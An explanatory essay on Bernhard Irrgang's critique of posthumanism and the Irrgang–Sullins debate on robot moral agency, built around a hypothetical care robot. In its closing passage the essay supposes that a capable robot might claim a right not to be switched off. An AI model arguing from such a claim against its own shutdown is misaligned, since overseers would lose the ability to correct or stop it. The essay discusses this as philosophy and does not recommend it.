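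Irrgang kept returning to the subject. A 2003 article in the journal *Ethica*, *Künstliche Menschen?* ("Artificial Humans?"), discusses cloning and genetic technology and mentions posthumanity in its subtitle. It may well be his, since it shares vocabulary with his later titles, but the library record names no author. His profile on the Swiss portal Philosophie.ch lists a 2016 essay called "Homo futura und Hypermoderne Technologie". "Hypermodern technology" was his term for a group of fields that, according to TU Dresden, included new genetic engineering, biomedicine, AI and robotics.

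We can't tell from the titles alone whether Irrgang changed his mind, but his arguments about robots stayed the same between 2005 and 2008. In both years he held that robots remain tools, and in the later paper he added that people who accept the limits of technology lose nothing "except some of our prejudices".

### What intelligent cooperation would ask of a designer

The publisher's summary of Irrgang's book does not define "intelligent cooperation". If a nursing home wanted a robot for the night shift, one designer might build a machine to replace the night nurse, while another might build one that lifts residents, fetches linen and calls the nurse when somebody is upset. Irrgang would presumably prefer the second robot.

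His papers suggest that the machine should do the routine work and leave the unforeseen to a person, who must be able to stop it. He thinks it good that robots have no world of their own, "because AI is technical intelligence". A machine that is good at different things from the nurse is more useful to her than one that imitates her. Windisch adds that Irrgang regards such systems as part of a culture, and that their effects can be understood only within social groups. The second designer would therefore have to spend some nights on the ward, because a robot that lifts residents perfectly may still ruin the ten minutes in which they used to talk to someone.

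The phrase leaves much undecided. If the lifting robot allows one nurse to do the work of three, she cooperates with it and the other two lose their jobs. Irrgang probably accepted some losses of this kind, since he considered robots better than people at some routine tasks. If so, "replacement" must mean more than replacing a worker, and the summary does not show where he drew the line. It also does not settle what to do if the robot looks after residents better without the nurse, in which case insisting on cooperation would give them worse care.

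The word "cooperation" is also open to question, because it suggests two separate parties. Hoff reports that recent philosophers of technology, including Don Ihde and Bruno Latour, refuse to treat people and artefacts as independent rivals, though they disagree about much else. For them, the central problem is not whether people still rule technology or AI has begun to take their place. Irrgang was close to this view when he wrote that technology helps to form the human world. His thesis still has an advantage for designers, because at some point they have to decide whether there will be a nurse on the night shift.

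### From "cannot" to "should not"

Even if Irrgang is right that no machine could be a human successor, it does not follow that engineers should not aim at replacement, because whether something is possible is a separate question from whether it is desirable. Cars replaced horses in the streets without being their successors in Irrgang's sense. Machines with no inner life could likewise take over people's work and then their decisions, and it would be little comfort that they were not true successors. Seyringer notes that many people in Germany and Austria responded to the American visions with the reassurance that artificial intelligence was impossible anyway. Those who relied on this had no argument left once the machines worked.

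Irrgang needs a premise about value to get from one claim to the other. He could say that the world matters because it contains beings to whom things matter. His view of machines would then support his thesis. If machines are not such beings, a world without people would have activity but no one to whom it mattered, and Moravec's patient would have died and left an excellent imitation. Serious doubt about whether machines are such beings would be enough, because the mistake would be irreversible and people might be unable to detect it from outside.

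But if machines could have experiences, the same premise might favour Moravec, whose machine successors could be more numerous and perhaps happier than we are. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, posthumanists hold that the matter should be decided by what is better. An opponent then needs a reason that does not depend on what machines lack. In a dissertation, Woelm rejects uploading even if it becomes technically possible, arguing that features such as mortality and embodiment ought not to disappear.

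A simpler reason is that people are already here and have a claim to stay. A landlord is not entitled to evict a family just because another tenant would take better care of the flat. I think this supports Irrgang's thesis better than anything he says about the limits of robots, and it would hold even if our replacements were conscious. But it is no argument against a volunteer who wants Moravec's operation. She needs to know whether she would survive it, and Irrgang would have to justify his claim about the lived body before he could warn her that she would not.

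## How was the book received, and what have readers objected to?

The warmest praise for *Posthumanes Menschsein?* came from Albert Borgmann, a philosopher of technology at the University of Montana. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, he writes that recent developments in research and technology had confused and worried people, and that Irrgang had used care and common sense to separate sense from nonsense, helping researchers and lay readers see the situation clearly. He does not say which ideas he considered nonsense. Borgmann was a likely admirer, since his own best-known work compared the wood stove, which a family had to feed and gathered around, with central heating, which only supplies warmth.

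The lines that the publisher reprints from the 2007 Society for Philosophy and Technology review are also favourable. The reviewer, whom the publisher does not name, calls the analysis highly sophisticated and writes that the book "meticulously investigates the boundaries" between the human and the posthuman. These lines cover the book's subject and philosophical range, but not its thesis about cooperation or whether the arguments convinced the reviewer. Any reservations would be in the rest of the review, which does not seem to be online. Searches turned up no reviews in German journals either, though they could easily have missed a printed review from 2006.

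### Later use of the book

Stefan Herbrechter counts the book among the more prominent early German critiques of posthumanism. He includes it in *Bibliographie* (2024), the list of works for his German introduction to the subject, along with Irrgang's three-volume *Philosophie und Technik*. The listing shows only that he thought the book worth including, and his approach is very different from Irrgang's.

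In *Unsere posthumane Humanität und die Vielfalt ihrer Formen* (2024), a chapter of the same introduction, Herbrechter treats people's pictures of cyborgs, robots and monsters as symptoms of human fears and wishes. He draws on Elaine Graham, who uses the phrase "ontological hygiene" for the effort to keep the category of the human clean. When genetic engineering alarms the public, for example, experts usually reassure people that humans are still in control. The line between human and non-human has then moved slightly, but it looks as absolute as before.

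Graham's point is about Western culture in general, but it would apply to Irrgang, who holds that robots remain tools. The 2007 reviewer praised him for investigating the boundary, but Graham would ask why he needs one. Irrgang could fairly answer that a nursing home has to know who is responsible for a mistake with medicines, and that studying its staff's fears won't settle this. The two approaches are closer on uploading. Herbrechter quotes N. Katherine Hayles, who was amazed that anyone could expect consciousness to stay the same in an entirely different medium, and Irrgang would have agreed with her.

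It is unclear how far other German authors used the book. Oliver Krüger first published his study of posthumanism in 2004, so he could have considered Irrgang's book only in the 2019 edition. Puzio (2021) had a more obvious reason to consult it, because her dissertation, *Über-Menschen*, deals with the anthropology of transhumanism.

In 2024, the year Irrgang died, the journal *Philosophischer Literaturanzeiger* published an obituary by Friederike Frenzel and Manja Unger-Büttner. Its article *Bernhard Irrgang* also discussed two of his other works over nineteen pages, and one of them, on robot consciousness, overlaps with the 2005 book. Irrgang often returned to the same subjects, so a reviewer would naturally choose a more recent work, and that choice doesn't suggest that anyone had rejected the older book.

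The reception of Irrgang's English writings is easier to trace. According to Windisch, John Sullins cited *Ethical Acts in Robotics* in 2006, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen cited it in *Moral Machines* (2009). Windisch also finds a citation in *Machine Ethics* (2011), edited by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, but that collection reprints Sullins's article, so this may be the same citation. In March 2007 an alert from the magazine *Ubiquity* announced another piece by Irrgang, on visions of technology, and called him distinguished. The Humanist Discussion Group circulated the alert in *20.515 new on WWW* (2007). George's *Bernhard Irrgang* (2017) reviewed his English book *Handling Technical Power* in the journal *AI & Society*.

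This difference in reach is weak evidence of a difference in quality. Anyone who reads English can read the fifteen pages of *Ethical Acts in Robotics* in an hour, while the book is in German, is fifteen times as long and costs 41 euros.

### Human ability as the only measure

The most detailed criticism of Irrgang's position also concerns the article, not the book. In a 2019 master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Arno Windisch examined *Ethical Acts in Robotics* and Sullins's *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, both published in 2006, using the same list of questions. He wanted to find out what part responsibility plays in deciding whether a robot is a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible.

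Windisch points out that Irrgang starts by asking whether computers or robots can act morally, but a page later asks, "are there human actions in Computer Science or in Robotics?" It is much easier to answer no to the second question. A dog cannot go for a human walk, but this does not show that dogs can't walk. Windisch finds the same human standard in the article's discussion of feelings, consciousness and freedom, and concludes that Irrgang measures moral agency only by human ability.

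He also finds that Irrgang leaves almost no room for degrees of agency. On his reading, Irrgang recognises three levels: some things do not act at all, robots act in an abstract sense by carrying out a pattern, and people act in the full sense. Moral agency exists only at the top level, where it is all or nothing. If so, there is no point in examining any particular robot for moral agency, because all robots are ruled out in advance.

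Windisch describes this position more than he attacks it, and there is nothing wrong with starting from human beings, since they are the only moral agents that everybody recognises. Sullins too compares his robots with nurses. A more serious problem is that the position doesn't allow for degrees of responsibility, although people differ in how responsible they are. Parents may blame a six-year-old who hits her brother, but they will blame a fourteen-year-old more, and a newborn not at all. Irrgang himself compares machines to newborn babies. He can hardly have thought that babies were morally responsible, so being human cannot be enough. Responsibility must also depend on some further ability, and children acquire their abilities gradually. Irrgang could reply that a child grows into a subject and a robot never will, but then his case rests on a claim about robots that he did not prove.

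Only part of this criticism applies to the book. The book shares the article's argument that a robot's behaviour can look like a person's without being human action, and Windisch's point about the human yardstick applies to that argument in both. But nothing known of the book shows that it denies degrees of moral agency. Its thesis about cooperation doesn't depend on such a denial either, since a designer could believe that robots will one day share the blame with nurses and still refuse to build one that replaces them.

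### Sullins's three questions

Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University, wanted to decide whether a robot is a moral agent without first solving the problem of consciousness. According to Windisch, Sullins excludes telerobots, which a person controls remotely, and asks three questions about the rest.

Sullins first asks whether the robot is autonomous, in the engineering sense that nobody else controls it directly. He then asks whether its behaviour is intentional. It is enough for the behaviour to be so complex that observers have to speak of an intention to do good or harm; he doesn't require intentions in a strict philosophical sense. Finally, he asks whether the robot is in a position of responsibility. It must fill a social role and behave in a way that we can make sense of only by ascribing to it the "belief" that it has a duty to someone.

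The care robot that brings Mrs Weber her tablet at eight would pass the first test at most, because its timetable is enough to explain what it does, without any mention of intentions. A later model might notice that she is unusually drowsy, hold back the tablet, check whether the night shift has already given her one and ring the doctor. It would be hard to describe this without saying that the robot was trying to protect her. On Sullins's account, it could then be a moral agent, even if it were neither conscious nor a person.

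Sullins defends this by appealing to a "reasonable level of abstraction", meaning a choice of how much detail to look at. A nurse might not seem free either if we looked only at her nerve cells. When we ask whether she neglected a patient, we look at what she did and why, and Sullins wants us to judge the robot in the same way. He requires only that the humans and machines involved have comparable intention and free will at the level where they interact.

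On this view, agency comes in degrees. In 2006 Sullins thought that no robot had a guide dog's mental abilities or would have them soon, but he wrote that some robots had "more in common with the guide dog than a hammer".

Irrgang could object to the second question. He remarks that people tend to attribute intelligence to computers. Whether observers need to mention intentions to explain a machine depends partly on what they know about it. A child may be unable to explain a wind-up toy without saying that it wants to reach the door, but the toymaker can easily explain it without mentioning wants. A robot might then lose its moral agency as soon as somebody explained how it worked. Sullins could answer that some machines are too complex for even their makers to explain without mentioning intentions. This answer has become stronger since engineers began to train systems that they only partly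 understand.

Windisch suggests material for another reply to Sullins, who wants a morality without minds but also says that a robot's beliefs must be "motivational" and that a care robot's program must understand its role in the health care system. Irrgang could ask what "motivational" and "understand" mean here. If the robot understands its role the way a nurse does, it seems to have a mind, but if it only behaves as though it understands, then perhaps it also only behaves as though it is responsible.

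Sullins would probably accept the second description. He might say that we also judge nurses only by their behaviour. Judging by behaviour works fairly well for actions, since we can say that holding back the tablet was right. It works less well for blame, because people who blame a nurse usually hope that she will regret what she did and mean her apology, and a robot without a mind could do neither.

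### Whom to blame

Suppose the later model mistakenly holds back a heart tablet that Mrs Weber needs, and she dies. Irrgang would consider the robot a cause of her death, but he holds that only people can be to blame, starting with the programmer.

Irrgang also makes human control a condition of responsibility, so when a robot gets out of control, the fault must lie with those who built it or put it on the ward. This gives the nursing home a good reason to ask questions before it buys a robot. But his view is less helpful if the robot had passed every test and the staff could have overruled it but had no reason to. Irrgang would then have to blame people who took proper care, or call the death an accident.

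Sullins writes that the programmers of autonomous machines are "somewhat responsible but not entirely", which leaves room for the robot to bear some of the responsibility. The manufacturer might gain a good deal if it could share the blame with the robot, but it is hard to see what Mrs Weber's family would gain, since the robot has no money and prison would not punish it.

Sullins's view does not necessarily excuse the manufacturer, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. Two people who rob a bank together are each fully guilty. But courts and insurers do divide costs, so a company could save money by arguing that the robot made the decision.

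Sullins's view of less capable robots is close to Irrgang's. He worries that police and military robots with limited abilities could make tragic decisions, and he would treat them much like trained animals, holding their owners responsible for most of what they do. The owner of a guard dog has to pay if it bites the postman, regardless of whether the dog has a mind. Sullins had a low opinion of the robots of 2006, so he would probably have agreed with Irrgang that people were to blame for most of the harm those robots did.

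Sullins mentions the responsibilities of capable adults together with their rights, and he thinks robots that fail the three tests cannot credibly claim either. A robot that passed all three might be able to claim both. A nursing home that wanted to blame such a robot for Mrs Weber's death might then have to consider whether the robot had a right not to be switched off.
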